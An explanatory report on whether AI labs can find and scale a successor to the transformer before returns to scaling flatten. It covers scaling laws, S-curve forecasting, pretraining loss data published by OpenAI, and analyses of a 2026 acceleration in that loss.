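# Whether AI labs can move to a new paradigm before returns to scaling transformers flatten

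## The question and the background it needs

Large language models are the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Nearly all the leading ones share one design, the transformer. The companies that build them, called labs in this report, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few others. For most of a decade, they have improved the models by adding computing power (compute), data and, more recently, training on tasks that can be scored. Each of these additions might one day improve the models less than it used to. If that happens before any lab has a better method running, progress will pause or slow until one does.

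The question therefore turns on two dates. One is the date at which the present recipe stops paying. The other is the date at which a successor is ready, and "ready" means more than invented: some lab must have built a version that matches or beats its best current system. Any pause lasts as long as the gap between the two. (Returns would probably fade over months or years, so "date" is a simplification on both sides.)

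Anyone who forecasts AI progress takes a position on this question, knowingly or not. Forecasters usually extend past trends, and extending them to 2030 means assuming either that transformers will keep improving or that something will replace them in time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, presents four OECD scenarios for 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration.

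### The transformer

A neural network consists of layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a strength, a number called a weight. During training, when the network makes an error, an algorithm shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over an enormous number of examples.

A language model receives text as a series of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each as a list of numbers. Handling context is hard because a word's meaning can depend on another word many pages back. Before 2017, the standard tool was the recurrent network, which processes tokens in order and carries a running summary from each one to the next. Step 500 depends on the result of step 499, so chips that can do thousands of calculations at once are idle much of the time.

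Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrence and kept only a mechanism called attention, which compares tokens with one another directly. From each token the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. Multiplying one token's query by another token's key gives a score for how much the second matters to the first. A function called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one, and the new representation of the token is the sum of all the values, each in proportion to its share. In compact form:

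Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values for the whole text, and d is the length of each key. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing so large that learning stalls. In "the cat slept because it was tired", a trained model might give "cat" a large share of the attention when processing "it". A transformer stacks many layers, alternating attention with a small network that processes each token separately. When the model generates text, a mask hides later tokens.

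Training can process all the tokens in a text in parallel, because the computation for one token doesn't depend on finishing the one before it. Vaswani and colleagues trained their larger model for three and a half days on eight graphics chips, and it beat every earlier system on a standard English-to-German translation test with a small fraction of the usual training computation. But attention compares every token with every other, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. A text twice as long needs four times as many comparisons. Several proposed successors to the transformer aim to reduce this computation.

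### Pretraining and loss

Training starts with a general stage called pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of data. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Developers call the resulting model a base model.

Success at this stage is measured by the loss, also known as log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss is calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of that probability, doing the same for every other token in the test text, and averaging the results. A probability of one half contributes 0.69 to the average, and a probability of one in twenty contributes 3.0,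 so a lower loss is better. The model must not have seen the test text in training.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by the company's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, puts the loss of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, at about 0.99 on a held-out body of the company's own code. That corresponds to a typical probability of roughly 37% for the correct next token. Loss can't fall to zero, because even a perfect reader couldn't predict real text with certainty, and Pachocki concedes that nobody knows where the floor lies. This makes a plateau hard to recognize from loss alone, since progress on loss must slow near the floor, yet he expects small gains there to correspond to larger leaps in ability.

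### Reinforcement learning, and compute at the time of use

A base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or finish tasks. Developers train it to do so in a second stage, called post-training. The most important part of that stage is now reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, the attempts are scored, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores may come from human preferences or from automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests or a sum is correct.

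Pachocki says pretraining creates a model's abilities and everything afterwards draws them out. Raschka similarly says that pretraining supplies knowledge, post-training gives access to it, and the "harness" (the software and tools around the model) lets the model apply it. This picture is useful but may understate the role of post-training. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, notes that the later stages of training have begun to use as much compute as pretraining, or more.

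Compute also matters after training, during inference, when people use the finished model, because the model can put more or less compute into an answer. "Reasoning" models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they reply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives high up until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that replied immediately answered "sugar cube". A reasoning model went through the clues, tried "pencil" and "candle", and answered "coffee bean", a better answer that took nearly twice as much text to produce.

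Chains of thought don't lower the loss, as Pachocki points out, but they greatly increase what a model can do. A lab can therefore spend compute in three places (pretraining, RL and inference), and returns in one can flatten while returns in another are still steep. Much of the disagreement about whether scaling "has hit a wall" comes from people looking at returns in different places.

### Why the weights are frozen

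Once training ends, the developer stops adjusting the weights and releases the model. The model can use new information that a user puts into a conversation, but its weights don't change, so it retains none of that information after the conversation is gone. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* likens such a model to a "brilliant amnesiac".

Developers have reasons not to let a model keep learning after release. Training a network on new material tends to damage what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Developers also test a model before they release it, and a model whose weights kept changing would soon differ from the one that passed the tests. Instead, they usually connect the model to search engines and databases, or train it further and ship an update. Whether this is enough is one of the main disputes about the current way of building models. People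 learn continually, and from fairly little experience. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article from the news site Transformer, compares the 50 supervised hours its author spent learning to drive with the more than 200 million miles that Waymo's self-driving system has covered.

### S-curves, alone and in chains

An S-curve, or sigmoid, is a path of improvement that starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off near a ceiling. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on a widely read blog, uses an epidemic as the standard case. A few infections become many, growth is exponential for a while, and then the disease runs out of people to infect. The simplest formula for such a curve is

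f(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

where L is the ceiling, m the midpoint and k the steepness. Long before the midpoint, this formula is almost indistinguishable from a plain exponential, and a low ceiling soon fits the data about as well as a high ceiling later. That is why "every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid" is true and also of little help to a forecaster. The essay's example is solar power, where official projections had growth levelling off year after year while deployment kept climbing.

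A field can keep progressing after any one technology in it levels off. The essay attributes the airspeed record to three or four generations of technology, including propellers and turbojets. Each improved until it neared its limits, and then a better one replaced it. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil turned this pattern into a general rule. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a historical study of such predictions, quotes his phrase "a cascade of S-curves", in which each technology levels off while the total keeps rising. *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (2025) models the history of AI as a series of waves. It places the midpoint of the current, third wave around 2024 and its plateau between 2035 and 2040, unless substantial new advances arrive. These dates are best taken as an illustration, because the midpoint of an unfinished curve can't be determined from early data.

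A chain of S-curves keeps rising only if new curves keep appearing. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) models overall capability as the product of several S-curves with evenly spaced midpoints. The product grows exponentially while many of the factors are still rising. Growth weakens as each factor levels off, and after the last midpoint the product flattens. In aviation, no new curve followed the ramjet, and the speed record has stood at about 3,500 km/h since ramjets reached their limit. Astral Codex Ten attributes this to a lack of economic and regulatory will to develop anything faster.

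### The optimistic answer

The case that AI will avoid such a halt has four premises and a conclusion.

1. The current curve still pays: more compute, data and RL still buy better models.
2. A better successor can be found.
3. The labs are searching for it now.
4. A lab could recognise the successor and scale it up quickly.

Therefore progress need not pause.

"Optimistic" here means only expecting progress to continue. One can hold this view and be alarmed by it. Its clearest statement, Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, warns people who think the need for a new method makes advanced AI a distant worry. The essay predicts that if scaling ever stalls, the labs will spend a few months in confusion, try out proposals they already have, and then resume scaling from where they left off.

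The first premise provides time, the second and third place a discovery within that time, and the fourth keeps the delay between discovery and use short. A stronger premise can partly make up for a weaker one. If scaling keeps giving returns for another ten years, a slow search may be enough, but if returns are already flattening, the successor has to be nearly ready today. The essay relies on only a weak form of the third premise, that a stock of usable ideas exists, whoever produced them, because it predicts that frontier labs "won't risk pursuing" new paradigms while language models still improve with scale.

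Each premise has doubters. Against the first, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* presents an approaching plateau as another interpretation of the recent trend. Understanding AI suspected diminishing returns as early as late 2024, in *Are transformer-based foundation models running out of steam?* According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's published loss curve is an artefact of measurement. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, makes the different claim that scaling language models will not by itself reach human-level AI. That could be true even if scaling keeps bringing returns for years.

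On the second premise, *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) finds that successive waves of AI research saturate earlier than the ones before, but describes the record since 2022 as too short for a firm conclusion. Genewein and colleagues think that true paradigm shifts are nearly impossible to forecast and tend to come only after the old method has reached its limit, which would be late for labs hoping to avoid a gap between paradigms.

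Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and has since left, disputes the third. *The Post-Transformer Era* quotes him complaining that scaling "sucked out all the air in the room" and left everyone doing the same thing.

On the fourth, Dubach argues in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* that the transformer won because it ran well in parallel on graphics chips, and that any successor must do the same. Genewein and colleagues add that a new paradigm may bring its own bottlenecks. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but Astral Codex Ten argues that most of that time went into building up scale, which the labs now have.

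## What it means for a scaling curve to flatten

The optimistic answer assumes that more compute still produces better models. Each increase in compute improves models less than the one before, but the scaling laws that labs use to plan training runs predict this, so shrinking gains are not evidence against the assumption. A model that performed worse than the laws predicted would be evidence against it.

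### The law and its floor

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters. When they plotted loss against training compute with both axes logarithmic, the points fell close to a straight line, which means loss roughly followed a power law. It was proportional to C^(−0.050), where C is training compute. Plots of loss against model size and data also gave straight lines, and doubling the number of parameters cut loss by about 5%. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend at the top of their range, but they expected one eventually because loss has a floor above zero.

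Their formula had no term for that floor. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, supplied one. They trained over 400 models and fitted

L(N, D) = E + P/N^p + Q/D^q

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor. The other two terms are the penalties for using a finite model and for training it on a finite amount of text. (Hoffmann and colleagues write A, B, α and β for P, Q, p and q.) A training run takes about 6ND operations, so a lab with a fixed budget has to trade size against data. If it always picks the best mix, the formula reduces to a law in compute alone:

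L(C) = E + A·C^(−α), with α = pq/(p + q)

E is the irreducible loss, and the loss above it is the reducible loss. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−α), so the reducible loss falls faster when α is larger.

Researchers infer E from the shape of the fitted curve, which is why *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) calls it the "estimated" irreducible loss. These estimates are easy to get wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, found that Hoffmann's published formula described the reconstructed data poorly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, treats the power law as a local empirical model whose slope can differ between regimes. Anyone who claims that returns have flattened therefore has to say which fitted curve the returns have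 fallen below.

The early history also includes a predicted ceiling that turned out to be false. Kaplan and colleagues advised labs to put most new compute into bigger models. With ten times the compute, a lab would use 5.5 times the parameters but only 1.8 times the tokens. If a lab followed this advice far enough, the loss predicted from compute would fall below the lowest loss possible with so little data. The two predictions crossed at around a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, and Kaplan and colleagues conjectured that transformer language models might reach their best performance there.

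Hoffmann and colleagues then found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. They trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as the earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, and beat it on a wide range of tests. When data grows that fast, Kaplan's two lines fall at almost the same rate, and the predicted ceiling mostly goes away because it was a limit of the training recipe.

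### Shrinking gains under an exact law

Suppose a model has a reducible loss of 0.50 and α is 0.05. (That is Kaplan's exponent, applied here only to the reducible part.)

| Compute | Reducible loss | Gain from the last tenfold rise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1× | 0.500 | |
| 10× | 0.446 | 0.054 |
| 100× | 0.397 | 0.048 |
| 1,000× | 0.354 | 0.043 |

(Gains are computed before rounding.) The gain shrinks at each step even though the scaling law holds exactly. Halving the reducible loss would take 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. Total loss falls proportionally more slowly. If the irreducible loss E is 1.0, the total falls by 3.6%, then 3.4%, then 3.1%, so a plot of it bends even on logarithmic axes.

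Returns flatten, as defined here, when multiplying compute reduces loss by less than the earlier law predicted. If the lab in this example reached 1,000× and measured a reducible loss of 0.385, returns would have flattened, because its loss would have fallen by 0.012 instead of the predicted 0.043. This strict definition doesn't cover expense. With an exponent this small, the next step could be too expensive to take even if the law held perfectly.

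### Four curves

A claim that AI progress has stalled may be about loss against compute, capability against compute, capability against time, or value against cost. Any of these can level off while another keeps improving.

Changes in loss can be a poor guide to changes in capability, and Pachocki expects this to happen as loss nears its floor. Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that smooth improvements in loss might hide qualitative changes. An appendix to *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* summarises one mechanism, which Sinha and colleagues described in 2025. If a single mistake ruins a task, and a model gets each step right 99% of the time with independent errors, it has an even chance of finishing 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of finishing 693. A gain of 0.9 percentage points, which looks like a plateau on a chart of step accuracy, therefore lets the model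 finish tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

The best-known chart of capability against time comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It plots each model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time, against its release date. GPT-4's horizon is about 4 minutes, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical critique of the chart. Because the chart doesn't show compute, the line could rise despite poor returns if labs increased compute fast enough, and a bend might mean only that they were increasing it more slowly. The horizons also depend on a statistical model of how success varies with task length, and an alternative model in the critique predicts success better overall than the critique's baseline.

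The curve of value against cost can improve even if no lab trains a better model. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and more efficient algorithms cut the compute cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. The curve could also worsen while capability improves, since more advanced systems may need much more compute. Genewein and colleagues think this is especially likely in contests such as cyber-defence, where attackers and defenders push each other to use more.

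### Slower inputs

If labs that had been multiplying training compute by five each year (0.70 orders of magnitude) began only doubling it (0.30), the yearly cut in reducible loss would shrink from 7.7% to 3.4%, assuming α is 0.05. This would look like flattening on a chart of capability against time, but the new models would still fall on the old line on a chart of loss against compute, only closer together.

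Progress in algorithms softens such a slowdown. Genewein and colleagues split the yearly growth of effective compute into 1.5× from hardware, 2.5× from spending and about 3× from algorithms. They round the product, about 11×, down to 10×. If spending stopped growing and the other two factors kept their pace, effective compute would still grow 4.5× a year, or 0.65 orders of magnitude instead of 1.05.

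A lab whose returns to scaling transformers have flattened still has its chips and can use them to look for a successor, but a shortage of chips, power or money, whenever it happens, leaves fewer resources for that search as well as for scaling.

### Hard cases

Flattening is easiest to interpret when a benchmark score is near 100%. A model that goes from 90% to 95% and then to 97.5% halves its errors at each step, but gains 5 points and then only 2.5. Because the test caps the score, only a harder test can show whether the model has stopped improving. METR introduced the time horizon partly because it has no upper bound.

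A scaling law that breaks is harder. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula for curves whose slope changes along the way:

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · ∏ (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢfᵢ)

Here x is the quantity being scaled, such as compute, and y is a measure of performance, such as error. Each factor in the product represents one break, where dᵢ is its location, cᵢ is how much the slope changes, and fᵢ is how gradual the change is. Without breaks, the formula reduces to the ordinary law. Caballero and colleagues fitted the formula to smaller-scale results and tested it on larger-scale results they had held back. It extrapolated best on 75% of the language tasks, while each of the four other formulas was best on at most 10%.

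A scaling curve flattens when it breaks to a shallower slope. The definition refers to the *earlier* law because a refitted law would predict the shallower slope, which would hide the break. But one disappointing model doesn't establish a lasting break. In double descent, performance gets worse with scale for a while and then improves again, and on some arithmetic tasks the slope suddenly steepens.

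A sharp break is also hard to detect in advance. With fᵢ at 0.25 and a moderate change of slope, a model at a tenth of the break's scale differs from the unbroken curve by less than 0.01%. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) accordingly treats extrapolations as inherently uncertain, even those from flexible formulas like this one.

A lab may also stop scaling because of cost. If its next model would have been as good as the scaling law predicted, returns have not flattened. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* blurs this distinction when it attributes a plateau in base models to the "prohibitive cost of scaling", which is a slowdown of inputs. However, anyone waiting for better models might not notice the difference. The airspeed record also stopped rising because no one was willing to pay to break it. Scaling the present recipe can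 therefore stop being worthwhile either because added compute improves models less than the law predicts or because the improvement is no longer worth the price.

### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

Forecasters who expect progress to level off often fit an S-curve to past results and read off the ceiling. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain why this usually fails. On a logistic curve, the growth rate at any moment is

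y′/y = k(1 − y/M)

where M is the ceiling and k the initial growth rate. When y has reached 5, a curve with a ceiling of 100 grows at 0.95k and a curve with a ceiling of 1,000 grows at 0.995k. The ceilings differ tenfold and the growth rates by less than 5%, which a little noise in the measurements will hide. The forecaster also has to estimate k from the same data. And the true curve may not be logistic. Sandberg and colleagues describe a family of S-curves that are purely exponential up to half their ceiling, so that even infinitely many perfect measurements below that point would reveal nothing about where the ceiling is.

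The blog post *Trying to fit a logistic curve* quantifies the problem with a simulation in which the true ceiling was 1 and each attempt used 16 slightly noisy points. The fitting software found no answer when the data covered only the early part of the curve, or when they ran up to the midpoint. With data well past the midpoint, the estimates ranged from 0.83 to 1.70. They narrowed to between 0.90 and 1.18 only when the curve was visibly levelling off.

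The failures are biased as well as noisy. Sandberg and colleagues found that fitted curves tend to put the inflection point, where growth begins to slow, close to the date of the forecast. They cite oil production as an example. In 1956, M. King Hubbert forecast that global production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Analysts have kept predicting an imminent peak since then, while production has kept rising.

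*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, the newest from November 2025, and put the inflection point at 6 June 2025. The S-curve had a squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. The paper concedes that this comparison is unfair, since its curve was chosen to minimise that error while METR's was fitted to the logarithms of the horizons. It claimed only that a plateau was plausible. Astral Codex Ten nevertheless ranks the fit first in its list of misidentified S-curves, because the next model released broke away from the predicted plateau. That is evidence against the plateau the paper predicted, but a later one remains possible.

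Astral Codex Ten suggests that people who don't trust any model of the process should instead assume by default that a trend will last about as long again as it already has. If the scaling era began in 2019, this rule gives it another seven years, with a 22% chance of ending within two. But the answer depends heavily on the starting date. If the relevant trend began with the first reasoning model in September 2024, less than two years before the essay, the same rule makes an end within two years more likely than not.

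### The "scaling wall" of December 2025

Shukla (2025), in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, tried to derive a limit to scaling from scaling laws and one broad test of knowledge and reasoning, MMLU-Pro. Shukla anchored an S-curve of accuracy to two models, Llama 3 70B at about 10^24 operations of training compute and Claude 4.1 at about 10^25, and took an exponent of 0.34 from Hoffmann and colleagues. The curve reaches 90%, which Shukla uses as a proxy for artificial general intelligence (AGI), at about 10^25 operations and levels off near 95%. The gain from each tenfold increase in compute falls from about 12 points at 10^25 operations to 3 points at 10^26 and less than 1 point beyond 10^27. Shukla concludes that scale alone is no longer the path to AGI.

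An S-curve has at least three unknowns (ceiling, midpoint and steepness), and the fit's two anchors can't determine all three, so the ceiling rests largely on assumption. Shukla tried other families of curves and found that they converged at high compute, but all the ones named also have ceilings.

Shukla also applies the exponent 0.34 to compute, but in Hoffmann's formula it belongs to model size. Hoffmann's third method has optimal model size growing as compute to the power 0.46, which makes the exponent on compute about 0.16. A tenfold rise in compute then leaves 69% of the reducible loss, whereas Shukla's figure would leave 46%, so Shukla's version has the loss falling far too quickly. The paper's reported returns are also inconsistent with one another, because it also gives a flat 1–2 points for each tenfold rise.

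Even a flawless version of this exercise couldn't show that returns had flattened, because it assumes that the loss law still holds and only converts the predicted loss into a score that can't exceed 100%. The proxy for AGI is also a problem, because the curve reaches 90% at the compute of its upper anchor, a model that was already on sale. The analysis does support the more modest conclusion that MMLU-Pro has little left to measure.

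### Efficiency doublings

Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, accepts the scaling law and asks what it costs to keep moving along it. Lu reads C as "logical compute", the work that a plain reference version of the model would require, and separates it from the physical burden of doing that work:

energy used = logical compute / efficiency

Efficiency covers chips, low-precision arithmetic, model designs that skip unnecessary work, and the software that keeps the chips busy. To reach a given reducible loss, a lab needs logical compute proportional to that loss raised to the power −1/α. When α is small, the compute needed rises steeply as the target loss falls, so Lu argues that scaling becomes unaffordable unless efficiency keeps doubling.

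Lu then puts the argument on a calendar. If the physical budget is the same every year and efficiency doubles r times a year, the share of reducible loss that remains after t years is

X(t) = (1 + (2^(rt) − 1)/(r ln 2))^(−α)

With Lu's exponent of 0.063 and efficiency doubling every two years, about 75% of the reducible loss remains after a decade. If efficiency doubles every 16 months, the rate an earlier study measured for image recognition, 69% remains. With no doublings, 86% remains. The 86% figure is optimistic because the formula treats all the compute used since the start as if it went into one model. A lab that trains each new model from scratch on one year's budget would make no progress without efficiency gains.

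The assumption of a constant budget is the weak point. Lu concedes that larger clusters and more power can supply part of the improvement, and they have recently supplied a great deal of it. Genewein and colleagues report that spending has grown 2.5-fold a year, which equals 1.3 doublings. Higher spending can therefore substitute for efficiency gains for a few years, so "requires" is too strong in the short term. Over a decade, it is about right, because ten years of 2.5-fold growth would multiply annual spending by roughly 9,500.

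## Whether returns to pretraining have flattened

Testing pretraining against the strict definition of flattening requires each frontier model's loss and training compute. Outsiders long had rough estimates of the compute but no losses. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of its base models, and Anthropic followed in December, but both companies plotted loss against time rather than compute. The losses establish that pretraining still produces better base models, but not that each multiplication of compute still reduces loss by as much as the scaling law predicts.

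### Missing models and a disappointing one

People began to suspect that pretraining had stalled when expected models did not appear. Anthropic released its mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and said a larger Claude 3.5 Opus would follow later that year. By December, Anthropic had not released Opus and had removed the promise from its website, according to Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*. Google's latest large model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, was a year old. Bloomberg reported that an upcoming version of Gemini was falling short of Google's internal expectations. The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's intended successor to GPT-4, improved on earlier models by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.

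In the same month, Sutskever said at NeurIPS, the largest academic conference on machine learning, that the era of pretraining was ending because the supply of internet text had run out. Nathan Lambert, who leads post-training at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, thought people were leaving out an important qualifier. He pointed out in an interview with Lee, *Nathan Lambert on the rise of "thinking" language models*, that Sutskever had spoken of the end of pretraining "as we know it", meaning the period when labs could scale quickly on internet text.

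The labs' announcements at the time were mostly about how good their smaller models had become. Anthropic said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet outperformed its previous top model, Claude 3 Opus, on a number of benchmarks, and Google made a similar claim about Gemini 2.0 Flash and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. Anthropic had not released Claude 3.5 Opus, but SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the chip and AI industries, claimed that the model had finished training and had scaled as expected. It said Anthropic was using the model privately to generate training data for Sonnet and to score Sonnet's attempts. Anthropic's prices make this plausible. It charged $75 per million output tokens for Claude 3 Opus and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so if it could transfer most of the large model's ability to the small one, it had little reason to sell the large one.

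This account conflicts with the press reports less than SemiAnalysis suggested when it told readers to ignore "the scaling deniers". A model can match the scaling law's prediction exactly and still disappoint a company that hoped for another improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, or that has to charge five times as much for it.

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and most observers were disappointed. In Transformer's October 2025 review of the episode, *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, a data analyst at the research organisation Epoch AI, says he believes OpenAI itself judged GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model. By then OpenAI had released GPT-5, which Epoch estimates used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Each earlier GPT generation had used roughly a hundred times more than the last, and GPT-5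 would have needed about 10^27 operations to keep to that pattern.

You's estimates suggest that OpenAI lacked the chips to scale up further, although it looked as if the company was giving up on scale. He estimates that it had around 500,000 graphics chips at the start of 2025. A training run of 10^27 operations would have needed at least 200,000 of them and probably more, so OpenAI would have had to commit roughly half its chips for three months. It also needed chips to serve customers (44% of its compute, on one estimate) and to run experiments. Releasing a model a hundred times larger every two years would require multiplying capacity by ten each year, which You considers unrealistic. He thinks releasing such a model every three years might be feasible, which would require capacity to grow about fivefold a year.

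Labs had also found that they could improve models more cheaply by training them to reason than by doing another huge pretraining run. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, said pretraining wasn't dead, and researchers at Epoch expected training compute to start rising again with GPT-6.

By late 2025 there were two explanations for the same events. Either bigger pretraining runs had stopped delivering the gains the scaling law predicted, or OpenAI had paused them because it was short of chips and other uses of compute gave better returns. GPT-4.5's pretraining loss would have helped to decide between them, but OpenAI hadn't published it.

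### OpenAI's loss series

Pachocki's post of November 2026 filled that gap. OpenAI measured the loss of the base models of 13 systems, starting with GPT-3.5, on one fixed set of held-out code from its own codebase. The post states some of the values, and thezvi describes where other models fall on the chart. Microsoft later scored one of its own models on the same set, which gives an approximate value for GPT-5.6 Sol. The last column converts each loss into a typical probability for the correct next token, as earlier for GPT-3.5.

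| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | lower than GPT-4 | |
| GPT-5.2 | little different from GPT-4 | about 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | similar to GPT-4.5 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | near 0.82 | 44% |
| The model behind OpenAI's recent mathematical results | about 0.76 | 47% |

GPT-6.2 Astra lies far below GPT-5.2 on the chart, and an unreleased internal model lies lower still.

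GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4 and can do far more, yet their base models predict OpenAI's code about equally well. thezvi concludes that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. GPT-4.5 was the exception. After December 2025, the loss fell further in a few months than it had in the preceding years, so a chart ending that month would have looked like strong evidence of a plateau in pretraining but been misleading.

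GPT-4.5, the model developed as Orion, disappointed the public, but it had a better base model than GPT-5.2, which came out later and which people preferred to use. OpenAI didn't clearly improve on GPT-4.5's base model until 2026. The larger pretraining run had therefore lowered the loss, which doesn't fit the sceptics' strongest claim, that bigger runs had stopped working. It is still unknown whether the loss fell as much as the scaling law predicted, because that depends on how much compute OpenAI used.

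Pachocki thinks a model's loss explains a great deal about its abilities. On his account, GPT-3.5's loss was low enough for fluent conversation, GPT-4's was low enough for productive use of a chain of thought, and losses below 0.8 brought "transformative capabilities" in cybersecurity and mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year, and the groundbreaking results began when it switched to the model with a loss of 0.76. He expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know which. thezvi accepts the story about mathematics but doubts that it shows lower loss caused the results, since nearly everything about these models improves with time. Ability rose enormously over the long interval between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 while loss hardly moved, which supports that doubt.

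### The break in February 2026

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted the series with two straight lines joined at a breakpoint. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes the internal model.

Going from 0.76 to Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 would take about five or six months if the new rate continues and roughly three years at the old one.

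However, the older, "slow" rate doesn't describe the years it covers well. The fitted line falls by about 0.07 from late 2022 to February 2026, less than the drop of about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone. GPT-5.2 ended up close to GPT-4, so the line averages over an early drop and a long level stretch interrupted by GPT-4.5. The newer rate is based on less than a year of releases, so it shouldn't carry much weight as a forecast either.

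In a footnote, Pachocki attributes the faster fall mostly to long-term investments in research and compute and only in smaller part to automation, though he adds that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on LessWrong, gives a more detailed version of this explanation and criticizes METR's analysis for leaving it out. According to gw, OpenAI spent about two years failing to scale up pretraining, while its researchers kept finding improvements and its stock of chips kept growing. Once OpenAI had fixed its problems, it could apply two years of ordinary research at once and then train several larger models in quick succession.

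gw has some evidence for this. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together, and that date is close to METR's breakpoint. gw guesses that GPT-6.2 Astra, or an internal model with the same pretraining, produced the mathematical results, which would put five or six months between Spud and that model. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three or four months, so there was time for another one. gw doesn't claim that this is definitely what happened, only that other explanations have to beat it.

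The alternative is that AI systems have begun to speed up research. METR also studied this at Anthropic, and thezvi summarises the study in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors.) METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and thought that AI's contributions to research probably caused most of the acceleration. It observed no diminishing returns strong enough to prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers can't check the part of the study most relevant to flattening. The study also measured the capabilities of finished systems, which combine gains from pretraining and every later stage of training.

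If OpenAI was working through a backlog, the fast decline should end when the backlog does. If the 0.76 model dates from around September 2026, as gw's guess implies, the average fall since GPT-4's release in March 2023 is about 0.04 a year, and a rate near that might be a better guide than either of METR's slopes. If AI research contributions are driving the fall, it should continue at the present rate or get faster. The data published so far can't distinguish between the two explanations. gw's seems the simpler one for the break itself, since OpenAI's own explanation is close to it and the timing fits, but AI contributions could still become the larger cause later.

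### How reliable the measurements are

OpenAI admits that the held-out set is small. This adds random error, but probably not enough to produce the drop in loss in 2026. If the set had only 100,000 tokens, and the losses on individual tokens were independent with a standard deviation of 2, the error in a model's average loss would be about 0.006. The true error would be larger because neighbouring tokens aren't independent, but much of it cancels when one compares models, since they are all tested on the same tokens. Loss fell by 0.15 from GPT-4 to the 0.76 model. An error of about 0.006 matters more for the level stretch, where loss may have been falling by a few hundredths or not at all.

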